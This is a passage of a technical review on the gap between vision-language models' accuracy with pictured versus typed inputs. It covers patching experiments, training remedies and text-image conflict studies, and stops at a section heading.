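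Chance could easily explain the smallest gains. The sentiment task has 245 pictures, so Qwen2-VL-7B's gain of 2.1 points is about five more correct answers. Pixtral's gain of 17.8 points is about 44 more, which is much harder to explain by a lucky choice of layers. Accuracy also rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions about ordinary photographs, though this test involved another search for good settings.

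Back-patching also sends the visual tokens through some layers twice, and the extra computation might help by itself. As a control, the researchers back-patched the vectors of the typed data, and the gain was smaller than for images in roughly 79 percent of the comparisons. This supports their explanation, but the typed versions often had little room to improve. Gemma already solved 99.0 percent of the typed calculations, so the control could add at most 1 point, compared with 12.5 points for the printed ones.

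Repeating the procedure on the same question lowered accuracy in nearly every case, so more computation does not automatically help. The researchers think repeated patching produces vectors too different from those the model learned to handle, which could hide any benefit of the extra processing.

Factual recall was the clearest exception in the control. For Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma, back-patching typed names helped more than back-patching photographs in over half of the comparisons.

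### Recognizing a landmark before recalling its country

The late-processing explanation should apply particularly well to factual recall. When a text question asks where the Perito Moreno Glacier is, the model is given the name and can begin retrieving facts about it in its early layers. When the model is given a photograph instead, it first has to recognize the glacier. If it only does so by a middle layer, the early layers that could have retrieved "Argentina" have already run.

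A similar problem occurs in models that handle only text. To name the mother of the transistor's inventor, a model must first identify the inventor and then retrieve a fact about him. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that models complete the first step in earlier layers and the second in later layers, which may no longer contain the necessary fact. Feeding a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the correct answer.

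Cohen and colleagues studied this problem in pictures with LLaVA-1.5-7B in 2024. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cohen's group found that the visual tokens stopped influencing the output after the middle layers, and suggested that too few layers remained to retrieve the fact. Venhoff and colleagues explain the problem slightly differently, arguing that the layers that retrieve facts come early and that late recognition bypasses them.

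Fourteen vision-language models each answered 1,000 questions about pictured subjects, and only questions whose subject the model could name were counted. Where a vision-language model had been built from a text-only model, the text-only model answered the questions with the subject's name in place of the picture. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. The table gives the scores of five models, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

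| Model | Name (%) | Picture (%) | Name, with steps (%) | Picture, with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

For every model here except Gemma, the name column shows results from the original text-only model. Training on images may have changed the knowledge stored in the vision-language model, so the difference between the columns may not be due only to the picture.

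Venhoff and colleagues examined three LLaVA models with large losses, along with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Using attribution patching, they found that the text-only models relied on early layers at the subject's name and on middle and late layers at the last position. Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL used both for pictures too, while the LLaVA models used only the middle and late layers at the last position.

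They also trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the classifiers did poorly until the middle-to-late layers, but in Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL they did well from the start. But the classifiers read the vectors at the question's words, not at the visual tokens, so they detect when an object's identity reaches the question. That could happen late even if the visual tokens contain the identity all along.

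For each LLaVA model, the causal test used 100 questions that the model had answered incorrectly and its text-only counterpart had answered correctly. The researchers took the outputs of the text-only model's early MLPs at the subject's name and inserted them into the same layers of the LLaVA model. This corrected 35 percent of the answers on average. Inserting the outputs at random positions corrected 16 percent, and back-patching the visual tokens corrected 13 percent.

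The result suggests that the LLaVA models lack something that early layers supply in text mode. It is weaker evidence that late recognition is the reason, because the inserted outputs may already contain the retrieved fact and so could help regardless of why the LLaVA model had failed to retrieve it. The comparison with random positions also favors the main method, because the researchers chose the position that most favored the text-only model's answer and used only questions where that answer was correct.

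The poor result for back-patching does not fit the late-processing explanation well, since moving the visual vectors earlier should have let the early layers use them. One possible reason is that the model assembles the subject's identity at the question's words, while back-patching is applied only to the visual tokens. Nikankin and colleagues similarly suggest that factual recall may need better processing at the question's words.

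Writing out steps should help too, because once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name enters the early layers as ordinary text. Pixtral-12B improved by 12 points with pictures and only 4 with names. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by 15 points, although it apparently recognizes objects early, while LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point. The researchers attribute that loss to less structured responses. Step-by-step instructions help some models, but late recognition doesn't explain the pattern of results very well.

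A model may also lack the fact that the question asks for. In *GraphSeer* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 6 percent of the questions on one benchmark when shown a photograph of the subject and 8 percent when the question named the subject. On another benchmark, the figures were 11 and 14 percent. Accuracy was only 2 or 3 points lower with photographs, and the model failed to answer most of the questions correctly in either form.

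### Do visual vectors change much inside the model?

The late-processing explanation assumes that visual tokens become more useful as they pass through the layers. Two studies found that they change surprisingly little.

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared visual tokens with words in context. They ran about 3 million short image descriptions through each language model and stored the words' vectors at eight layers. For each visual token, they looked up the five most similar word vectors from any of those layers, and GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words related to the picture. Across 15 vision-language models, an average of 68 percent of visual tokens passed this test. The test was generous, since a single related word was enough and could refer to something outside the token's own part of the picture.

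Visual tokens resembled the middle-layer representations of words as soon as they entered the language model. In one model, most of the closest matches at entry came from layer 8, and in another, most came from layer 16 throughout the model. The tokens also changed very little from layer to layer. The method also worked on printed text. For example, in one model, the closest match for a patch showing the word "couch" was "couch".

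This suggests another explanation for the rising similarity that Nikankin and colleagues measured between visual tokens and typed words at the same layer. A typed word's vector doesn't depend on context when it enters the model, but it changes as the model processes the sentence. If visual tokens start out resembling word vectors from layer 8 or 16, same-layer similarity will rise even if the visual tokens don't change, because the word vectors become more like them.

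Both findings could therefore be correct, even for Qwen2-VL-7B, which appears in both studies. But if the visual tokens hardly changed between layers, copying later ones into earlier layers should have had little effect. The effect was fairly small for Qwen2-VL-7B on ordering and factual recall, but not for Pixtral on sentiment. Krojer and colleagues did not test Pixtral, and nine of their 15 models used frozen language models, so Pixtral's visual tokens may change more. A small change in a vector's direction could also carry the information that decides an answer, and back-patching can change the vector's length, which cosine similarity does not measure. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the visual tokens' similarity to words affects a model's answers.

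*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visual tokens change from layer to layer in PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers. The cosine similarity between a visual token's representations in consecutive layers stayed high through the first ten layers and then declined, falling to about 0.91 between two of the later layers. The researchers conclude that the model processes the text first and retrieves visual information only near the end.

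Small changes between neighboring layers can add up to a large change overall. If a vector changed over 17 steps, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 between consecutive vectors and each change in an unrelated direction, the first and last vectors would have a cosine similarity of only 0.42.

In their patching experiment, the researchers inserted visual vectors from layers 2 to 4 into the last three layers and measured the effect on the output with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence averaged 0.20 for visual vectors and 34.23 for text vectors. They take this as proof that visual vectors undergo almost no transformation. However, the result would be the same if the vectors had changed but the model had already taken the information it needed from them, which is what Cohen and colleagues reportedly found in LLaVA. Inserting vectors from an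 unrelated picture would help distinguish these explanations. If that also left the output unchanged, the model would no longer be using the visual tokens by then. Inserting the early visual vectors into the middle layers had a larger effect, with an average divergence of 0.89, so the vectors were not fully interchangeable there.

The evidence that PaliGemma does not use the image until late in its processing is also weak. Part of that evidence is that the average visual token receives much less attention than the average text token. But there were 1,024 visual tokens, so an average weight of 0.0005 would give them about half of all attention. The reported peak of 0.0013 would give them more than 100 percent, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong.

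Shanbhag and colleagues used only 100 to 200 images for most experiments and asked a single question, how many objects the image contained. One test on a larger PaliGemma model used 82 images. When they switched off the attention heads that focused most on the picture, the share of captions judged accurate fell from 83 to 66 percent. The share of correct answers to questions rose from 68 to 72 percent, then returned to 68 as they switched off more heads. The study is therefore much more useful for challenging the assumption that visual vectors develop steadily than for explaining wrong answers.

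### Different routes for different questions

How the model uses visual information also affects whether that information arrives too late. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, distinguish two routes. The information can move from the visual tokens to the last position directly, or it can pass through the question's words first.

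They took pairs of pictures that required different answers to the same question. While the model processed one picture, they replaced the vectors at the question's words with those from the other picture, at every layer, and checked which picture the answer matched. If the information travels through the words, the answer should switch. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the share of answers that did so was:

| Task | Simple drawings (%) | Photographs (%) |
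|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Locating one object relative to another | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Locating one object within the picture | 0.0 | 89.9 |

The model named objects by reading the visual tokens directly, and it compared positions through the question's words. When it located a single object, the route depended on the type of picture, perhaps because photographs contain other objects that the model must first rule out. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model named objects through the question's words too. The researchers confirmed the main findings in other models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, which failed on Marissa's hike.

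The timing problem should therefore be worse for some tasks than for others. When the model compared positions, the question's tokens already held the needed visual information by the middle layers. Replacing the visual tokens after that no longer affected the answer, so any later improvement in them would come too late to help. When the model named an object, the visual tokens still affected the answer in late layers.

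Salazar and colleagues also blocked the last position from reading the visual tokens. This barely affected accuracy, even for naming objects, because the model could switch to the other route. Someone who ran only this experiment might conclude that the model never used the direct route. Swapping parts of circuits could mislead in a similar way, because components chosen for pictures may be able to process the question about a typed list without normally doing so.

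None of these tasks involved reading a printed problem. To solve a printed problem, a model has to recognize the digits and work out how they relate, so it might use either route or both. The closest evidence comes from the printed calculations in Nikankin and colleagues' study, which were among the tasks where back-patching helped Gemma most. Late processing may therefore contribute to errors on printed text, but how much is uncertain until someone chooses the back-patching layers on one set of questions and tests them on another.

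## Training data and training methods

The patching experiments leave open how a model came to handle images worse than text. Many researchers blame an imbalance in training, but that phrase covers at least four different claims:

- Models learn from far more text than images. If this causes the gap, adding text-only examples should widen it and adding images should narrow it.
- In many training examples, the text already contains what the image shows, so a model can answer without using the image. Deleting the duplicated information from the text should then narrow the gap, even if the number of images stays the same.
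- Training pairs image questions with short answers. A model should then write less for an image than for text and lose most on problems that take several steps.
- Training rewards a model only for predicting text. Its visual vectors should then lose details that don't help predict the next word, and a model that also has to predict parts of the image should keep more of them.

Researchers have tested the claim about duplicated information most directly, using geometry problems. They have tested the claim about quantity only by adding a little data late in training. One remedy for short answers fits the explanation. Text-only prediction has an alternative training method, but its developers did not measure the gap between answers to text and image questions.

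### Adding text, or replacing words with pictures

A typical vision-language model joins a language model trained on trillions of words to a vision encoder trained on a smaller collection. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) list this difference in training data among the likely causes of text dominance, a model's tendency to follow text over other inputs. But they did not vary the training data, and they say they cannot fully separate its influence from the task's. They also increased the imbalance in attention without any training, by feeding a model the same audio tokens five or ten times.

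*TokenSwap* comes closer to a test. It used the same method to build both a benchmark and a training set. For the training set, it took typed requests from Magpie-Pro, a public collection of instructions and responses, replaced words with pictures and left the responses unchanged. This produced 116,722 examples with an average of 1.75 pictures each. It also kept the original typed version of every example for comparison.

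Developers usually train a model in two phases, first on a huge general dataset (pre-training) and then on examples of requests and good responses (post-training). The researchers started from the pre-trained version of Qwen2-VL-7B. Because that model's developers haven't released their post-training data, the researchers used a public set made for the LLaVA models. They trained one copy of the model on that set alone, a second on the set plus the typed examples, and a third on the set plus the examples with pictures. They repeated the comparison with InternVL3-8B, using 12 percent of the data.

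| Post-training data | Qwen2-VL-7B, gap (points) | InternVL3-8B, gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA set only | 23.2 | 30.3 |
| With added typed examples | 26.8 | 32.4 |
| With added picture examples | 16.7 | 23.0 |

The typed examples widened the gap in both models, as the quantity claim predicts, but the effect was small. In InternVL3-8B, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on typed questions and fell by 0.9 points on pictures, a change of fewer than 20 questions in each case. The effect of a small addition at the end of training is also weak evidence of how the trillions of words used at the beginning affected the gap.

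The picture examples helped more. InternVL3-8B rose from 43.8 to 51.8 percent on questions with pictures, while its score on typed questions hardly changed. The gain could have come from seeing more images or from having to use them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because replacing a word with a picture both adds an image and deletes the word. Training another copy on examples that add the pictures but keep the words would separate the two effects.

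The benefit did not depend on adding the data after pre-training. The gap also narrowed when the researchers continued pre-training on the picture examples, without the responses, and then gave the model the ordinary LLaVA post-training. It narrowed as well when they used existing images from the LLaVA data instead of generated ones. This makes it less likely that the model had learned only to recognize one generator's style, which was a concern because the training examples and the benchmark came from nearly the same procedure.

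Performance on other tasks hardly changed. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, the four versions with picture training scored between 63.5 and 63.9 percent, compared with 63.8 without it. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, all four scored 0.2 to 0.8 points below the baseline. The researchers call this no noticeable degradation, which seems fair, but because all four scores fell, reading ability is worth checking in a larger training run.

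They also tried using the method to improve reading, with pictures of single words. A training question might ask for the word before "mission" in "They planned a quick … mission at dawn", with a picture of the word "RESCUE" in the gap. Accuracy on new pictures of words rose from 90.0 to 92.7 percent. A model trained on pictures of objects improved almost as much on this test, to 92.0 percent, but training on pictures of words did not improve accuracy on questions with pictures of objects (43.9 percent, compared with 44.7 before).

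Even after training, Qwen2-VL-7B lost 16.7 points when pictures replaced words, so about 70 percent of its original gap remained.

### Geometry problems with and without the conditions

Yao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs*, tested the claim about duplicated information. They used PGPS9K, a collection of about 9,000 geometry problems whose diagrams show every length, angle and relation needed for the answer. In one problem, the text says that CB is perpendicular to CA, that AC is 24, that AB is *y* and that the angle at B is 30 degrees, and it asks for *y*. The diagram shows all of this too. (The answer is 48, because the side opposite a 30-degree angle in a right triangle is half the hypotenuse.)

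The researchers gave the models each problem in two versions. The text-centered version contains the diagram, the typed conditions and the question. The image-centered version contains the same diagram, but its only text is "Find *y*" and an instruction to take the conditions from the image.

The model has the diagram both times, and the only change is whether a typed copy of the diagram's contents comes with it. The difference between the two scores therefore measures how much the typed copy helps, which is different from comparing the same question in text mode and in image mode. A model could read printed questions perfectly and still do badly without the typed copy, because it has to work out which angle a "30°" in the diagram belongs to.

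It helped all ten models that Yao and colleagues tested. GPT-5 solved 94 percent of the problems with it and 80 percent without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 92 and 74 percent, though the researchers gave these two models only 50 problems. They write that stronger models tend to have larger gaps, but Qwen3-VL was the strongest open model on PGPS9K and had the smallest gap of all, 2.7 points.

They then trained Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model generates several solutions to each problem, and training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. They trained one copy on the text-centered version of the problems and another on the image-centered version. The first three rows of the table show the results for the 7B model. The other rows show attempts to combine the strengths of both.

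| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text-centered (%) | Image-centered (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 30.0 | 7.8 |
| Conditions typed | 74.2 | 53.8 | 20.5 |
| Conditions only in the diagram | 63.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| Both kinds, mixed | 70.1 | 65.7 | 4.5 |
| Typed first, then only in the diagram | 70.6 | 66.3 | 4.3 |
| The same two stages, with an alignment loss in the first | 73.4 | 67.9 | 5.6 |

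Training with the typed conditions more than doubled the gap, but it also raised image-centered accuracy by 24 points, so it did not make the model worse at using diagrams. The image-centered score was 79 percent of the text-centered score before training and 72 percent afterwards, so the gap grew only moderately in proportional terms. The comparison between the second and third rows is stronger evidence because the problems and diagrams were the same. Deleting the typed copy raised the image-centered score by 6.6 points and lowered the text-centered score by 10.8. The 3B model showed the same pattern, with a gap of 17.3 points after training with the typed copy and 0.7 after training without it.

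The claim about duplicated information predicts this result. But each copy also did best on the kind of problem it had practiced, which would happen with almost any two formats. A more precise test would include a copy trained on the typed conditions without diagrams. If it scored as well on image-centered problems as the copy trained on both, that would mean the copy trained on both had learned nothing from the diagrams when it could read the conditions instead.

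### Staged training and the alignment loss

The staged training in the fifth row is a curriculum, in which the model first learns to solve problems with the typed conditions and then without them. Yao and colleagues report that this generally matches or beats mixing the two kinds of problem, but the difference was less than a point for the 7B model, and mixing was better by more than 2 points for the 3B model.

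The alignment loss uses the fact that the two versions of a problem have the same solution. The model first writes a solution to the text-centered version. If the answer is correct, the software goes through the solution token by token and computes two sets of probabilities for the next token, *q_t* with the conditions typed and *p_t* with the conditions only in the diagram. The loss is the average KL divergence between them over the *T* tokens of the solution:

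(1/*T*) Σ_t KL(*p_t* ‖ *q_t*)

The software treats *q_t* as fixed, so this loss changes only how the model behaves without the typed conditions, pushing it to continue the solution as it would with them. The researchers added the loss to the reinforcement-learning objective with a small weight of 0.01.

The loss alone raised the 7B model's image-centered score from 52.7 to 54.3 percent. Most of the improvement in the last row of the table came from the second stage, which trained the model without the typed conditions. Yao and colleagues recommend combining the curriculum with the alignment loss, which gave the 7B model its best scores. For the 3B model, simple mixing scored higher than this combination on both kinds of problem. The safest conclusion is that a model needs training on problems whose conditions appear only in the diagram, and that the order and the extra loss matter less.

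The 7B model's gains transferred poorly to MathVerse, another set of geometry and mathematics problems that come in versions with more or less of the information typed. The last three recipes in the table raised the model's image-centered score on PGPS9K by 36 to 38 points, but raised its score on MathVerse only from 45.8 percent to between 48.3 and 50.6 percent. The 3B model gained 13 to 15 points on MathVerse, perhaps partly because it started lower and learned how to set out an answer.

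The researchers attribute the weak transfer to differences between the diagrams. PGPS9K marks parallel lines and equal segments with symbols, while MathVerse often leaves the solver to infer them. A model trained on PGPS9K may therefore have learned to read the symbols instead of the geometry. If so, training without the typed conditions taught the model to use one style of diagram rather than to reason from images in general.

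### Training on the model's own typed solutions

Training can also target the length of the response. When Sun and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B arithmetic problems as pictures, it usually skipped the intermediate steps. They suggest that models are trained on too many image questions with short answers, but they did not test this. They tried to correct the behavior with self-distillation, which means training a model on its own outputs.

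They first gave the model about 7,000 typed training problems from GSM8K and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. Every step of these solutions came from the model itself. They then paired each solution with a picture of its problem and trained the model to produce that solution from the picture. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. A run took about two hours on a single H100 processor.

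On new GSM8K problems, the model's accuracy in image mode rose from 30.71 to 92.72 percent. Its text accuracy rose slightly, to 94.09 percent, so the gap shrank from 62.85 to 1.37 points. For InternVL3-8B, the same procedure reduced the gap from 35.48 to 0.16 points. This experiment compares the same question in text and in an image, which the geometry experiment did not.

Sun and colleagues also trained models on MMLU and tested each model on the benchmarks it had not been trained on. Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on GSM8K fell to 8.57 points after training on MMLU alone, which suggests that the model had learned something general about answering from images.

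InternVL3-8B's score on pictures of MMLU questions rose from 33.9 to 68.0 percent after it was trained only on arithmetic. That training can't have taught it the law or history that MMLU covers. Before training, the model had scored 69.1 percent when the researchers gave the instruction as text alongside the picture, so it already had the knowledge it needed. Most likely the training taught it to follow an instruction that appears inside an image.

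After training on MMLU, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap between text and image accuracy on that benchmark fell from 7.43 to 0.47 points. Its image score rose by less than a point, to 71.7 percent, so its text score must have fallen from 78.4 percent to at most 72.2 percent. The gap closed mainly because the model got worse at typed questions, although the paper states that all models maintained or improved their text performance. Because an accuracy gap can always shrink this way, both scores should be reported with it.

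### Which part of the model needs the training

The researchers repeated the GSM8K training of Qwen3-VL-8B while allowing only some of its parts to change.

| Part trained | Text mode (%) | Image mode (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.56 | 30.71 |
| Language model only | 94.09 | 92.72 |
| Vision encoder only | 93.25 | 85.29 |
| Both | 93.30 | 92.57 |

When only the language model changed, the vision encoder still produced the same vectors for each picture, and the model solved nearly all the problems from them. Those vectors must therefore have contained the necessary words and numbers from the start. This agrees with the model's accurate transcripts and rules out the explanation that the encoder loses the text.

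Changing only the vision encoder raised accuracy by 55 points, while the language model's weights stayed the same. The language model could therefore already write out a solution from visual vectors, but it needed somewhat different vectors.

Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting the language model is the key factor, but their results support a weaker claim, since changing the encoder alone produced 88 percent of the same improvement. The problem seems to be a mismatch between the encoder and the language model, which training either one can correct.

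The paper attributes the encoder result to better alignment between visual and text vectors. That is possible, but the training rewarded written solutions, not similar vectors. The encoder may instead have learned to add something to every picture that makes the language model start writing steps, much as a phrase like "think step by step" does in a prompt. Comparing the vectors for typed and pictured problems before and after training would help decide between these explanations.

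The table also happens to show how much scores can vary by chance. A typed problem never passes through the vision encoder, so training only the encoder should not have changed the text score. It changed by 0.31 points, about four of the 1,319 problems, presumably because the researchers allowed some randomness in the output. The difference between training the language model and training both parts is only 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

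In another comparison, the researchers kept the wrong solutions in the training data, and image accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. They infer that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its correctness. But the model solved about 94 percent of typed test problems, so if it did similarly well on the training problems, the unfiltered data contained few wrong solutions. The result is useful to anyone without an answer key, but it doesn't show what would happen if half of the solutions were wrong.

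### Training a model to predict parts of an image

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, attribute the imbalance to training the models only to predict text. They found that the vectors for different patches of an image became more alike in the deeper layers, which they interpret as a loss of visual information.

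Some of that loss may be harmless. The model computes its answer from the final layer's vector at the last position. No later layer uses the final vectors at the image's positions, so they can all look the same without changing the answer. Only a loss in earlier layers, before the model has extracted the relevant information from the image, could affect the answer.

The LaVer method hides a random selection of the visual tokens and trains the model to match the output of a second copy of itself at those positions. The second copy receives the complete image, and its weights are a running average of the model's. During this training, the model also learns to predict text as usual.

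Adding the prediction objective alone lowered the average score over 17 benchmarks from 55.7 to 53.8 percent with an encoder called SigLIP 2. The model could satisfy the new objective by giving all patches similar vectors, which are easy to predict but nearly useless. Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty for patch vectors that resemble each other more than the second copy's do, which raised the average to 57.9 percent. The complete method improved the average by 1.2 to 2.7 points across six ways of turning images into vectors.

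LaVer also lets visual tokens exchange information in both directions and gives them two-dimensional position codes. With a CLIP encoder, these two changes raised the average from 50.6 to 52.0 percent without image prediction, and the complete method reached 53.2 percent. More than half of the improvement therefore came from these architectural changes.

These results support the idea that an additional visual objective can help a model use images. The benchmarks don't measure whether it narrows the answer gap, because they have no typed versions of the same questions. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the score with SigLIP 2 rose from 536 to 639, so the method might reduce misreading, but with the stronger encoder from Qwen2.5-VL the score rose only from 813 to 815.

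### Faces that a model can draw but not describe

Some newer models produce images as well as text. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) found that even when one set of weights handles both, what a model learns about something, such as a face, is often not available for both drawing and describing it. ChatGPT-5 drew nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, described them. The drawings violated about 6 percent of the requirements on a checklist of details, compared with 45 percent for the descriptions.

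The internet contains many copies of famous posters and few thorough descriptions of them, which could explain the difference. To control what the models had learned, the researchers invented 600 people, each with a name and a portrait. They trained two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw each portrait from its name, changing only the weights of each model's language model. The trained models mostly drew the right eye color, hair color, hairstyle and accessories. On multiple-choice questions about the same features, they scored little better than the 20 percent or so expected from guessing.

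Memorizing whole pictures doesn't explain this. A second experiment used made-up words for shapes, positions, colors and patterns, and the models could draw combinations that had not appeared in training. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97 percent of its drawings, but it scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing when asked in words what the made-up term for a position meant.

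Both tasks began with typed words, so the experiment compares two kinds of output and does not measure the answer gap between two kinds of input. But it shows that the language model itself can learn something in training and still be unable to use it for another task. Training rewarded the model for drawing but never for describing, and only its drawing improved. Aerni and colleagues compare this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer questions about B with A. The result is a reason to doubt that a model will apply what it learned from typed problems to pictured ones merely because the same weights process both.

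### A successful remedy may not reveal the cause

A remedy that closes the gap does not establish what caused it. Self-distillation taught Qwen3-VL-8B to write out its steps for pictures and the gap disappeared, but this does not show that training on short answers caused the gap. The same model's gap on GSM8K has at least three remedies. Training the language model removes nearly all of it, training the vision encoder removes most of it, and having the model transcribe the picture and then solve its own transcript removes it with no training. If each remedy identified the cause, the language model, the encoder and the form of the input would all have to be the cause.

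The same remedy can also work on faults with different causes. A model trained on thousands of image questions with one-word answers might respond to a picture of a printed problem with a bare number, and so might a model trained on hardly any such pictures. Training on pictures of problems paired with written solutions would probably help both, by replacing the first model's learned tendency to give short answers and by supplying examples that the second model's training lacked.

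To test whether a factor causes the gap, researchers have to change it in training and see whether the gap changes. Yao and colleagues did this with the typed conditions, and *TokenSwap* with additional text. But these experiments started from models that already had a gap, which was 7.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry. They show that a factor can widen or narrow a gap, which makes it only a plausible cause of the original one.

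Testing the claim about short answers would require a similar experiment. Researchers could take a model that has not yet learned to answer questions about images and train two copies on the same pictured problems, one with only final answers and the other with written solutions. If only the first copy skipped steps on new pictures while still writing them out for typed problems, that would show that the short answers caused the skipping.

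## What models answer when text and image disagree

If the text gives Marissa's trail as 12 miles and the signpost in the picture reads 10, a model that calculates with 12 may still be able to read the sign. A model could answer every question correctly in both formats, and so show no accuracy gap or inconsistency, yet still follow the text in every conflict, an extreme case of text dominance. Another model might often misread pictures and still follow them whenever they contradict the text. To find out whether a model could have used the source it didn't follow, researchers also have to test it with each source alone.

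### False descriptions beside photographs

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) added text to 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and webpages. For all but the webpages, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and a similar one that supported a wrong answer. For example, the false description of a pizza with green pepper mentioned broccoli florets. A third version added an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The prompts warned the models that the text might contain errors.

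Each model answered from the image alone, from the text alone and from both together. The researchers then took the questions where the image-only and text-only answers differed and calculated a Text Preference Ratio (TPR):

TPR = (answers matching the text-only answer) / (answers matching either the text-only or the image-only answer)

With false descriptions beside photographs, six of the ten models scored as follows:

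| Model | Accuracy, image alone (%) | Accuracy, false text added (%) | TPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 79.5 percent of the questions correctly from the photographs alone, so it could use most of them. Its accuracy fell by 51 points because it followed the false text.

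The ratio can mislead when read without the accuracy scores. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B have nearly the same ratio, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 points and Qwen's by 35. The ratio also leaves out answers that match neither source, and it compares answers by their exact wording, so "pepper" and "green pepper" would count as different.

A high ratio is also not a fault when the description is true. If the text-only answer is right and the image-only answer differs, the image-only answer is usually wrong, so the model should follow the text. True descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 78.4 to 89.3 percent.

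Text dominance varied with the task. GPT-4o's text dominance ratio was 18 percent for documents and 49 percent for mathematical figures. For webpages, the models had to name the brand from a screenshot and the page's code. The researchers had inserted an invented brand name into the code, a trick phishing sites can use to evade detection. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall, but Molmo-7B's dropped from 87.4 to 41.4 percent.

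The models mostly ignored the unrelated passages. On the photographs, the ratio stayed below 5 percent for eight of the ten models. Instructions had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 16.8 percent with instructions to focus on the text and 14.2 percent with instructions to focus on the image. Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when the text came before the image.

### Asking for one source by name

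"What green veggie is on the pizza?" doesn't specify whether to use the image or the description, so a model that answers "broccoli" may have trusted the description. Hua, Yun and Pavlick removed this ambiguity in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025). They paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked either what was in the image or what the caption said. The answer options included both objects. Because each question specified a source, naming the object from the other source was an error.

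InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often favored the image, naming the pictured object even when the question asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors depended on the dataset. On Pascal VOC, which contains ordinary photographs, it reported the image correctly 91.7 percent of the time and the caption 86.0 percent. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, it reported the caption correctly 98.3 percent of the time but the image only 34.5 percent.

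The "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues reported is therefore not a general property of vision-language models. The two studies used different models and different questions. Deng and colleagues always counted the image as correct and never asked models to report the text, so their test could not detect a model that follows the image when it should report the text.

### Both sources are present inside the model

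Hua and colleagues tested whether models answer from the wrong source because they have lost the information from the right one. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal vectors. One probe predicted the object in the picture and another the object named in the caption. On Pascal VOC, both were highly accurate after the early layers, whichever source the question asked about. A third probe predicted whether the picture and caption agreed, and its accuracy approached 100 percent in the last layers.

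This suggests that the failure occurs after the model has taken in both sources, when it selects what to report. But a probe can find information the model never uses, a limitation Hua and colleagues acknowledge for the agreement probe.

They also sorted the vectors into clusters and checked whether the clusters matched the pictured objects or the captions better. The better the last layer's clusters matched the requested source, the higher the model's accuracy (a correlation of 0.94). This correlation is less informative than it sounds, because the model computes its answer from the last layer, so vectors there will tend to cluster by the answer it is about to give.

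The researchers got better evidence about how the model selects a source by multiplying the output of single attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by ten. One head, which they call a router head, promoted whichever source the question asked for. Two others promoted the image or the caption regardless of the question.

| Head amplified | Pascal VOC, image (%) | Pascal VOC, caption (%) | CIFAR-10, image (%) | CIFAR-10, caption (%) |
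|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| Router head | 95.2 | 92.3 | 44.5 | 98.1 |
| Image head | 96.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 90.5 |
| Caption head | 73.5 | 96.3 | 24.8 | 99.3 |

The researchers found these heads using Pascal VOC, so the gains on CIFAR-10 didn't come just from picking the best heads for that dataset. The gains show that some of the missing image information was available but the model had failed to select it. Even with the image head amplified, the model reported fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. It may also have had trouble recognizing such tiny pictures.

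### Noticing a contradiction

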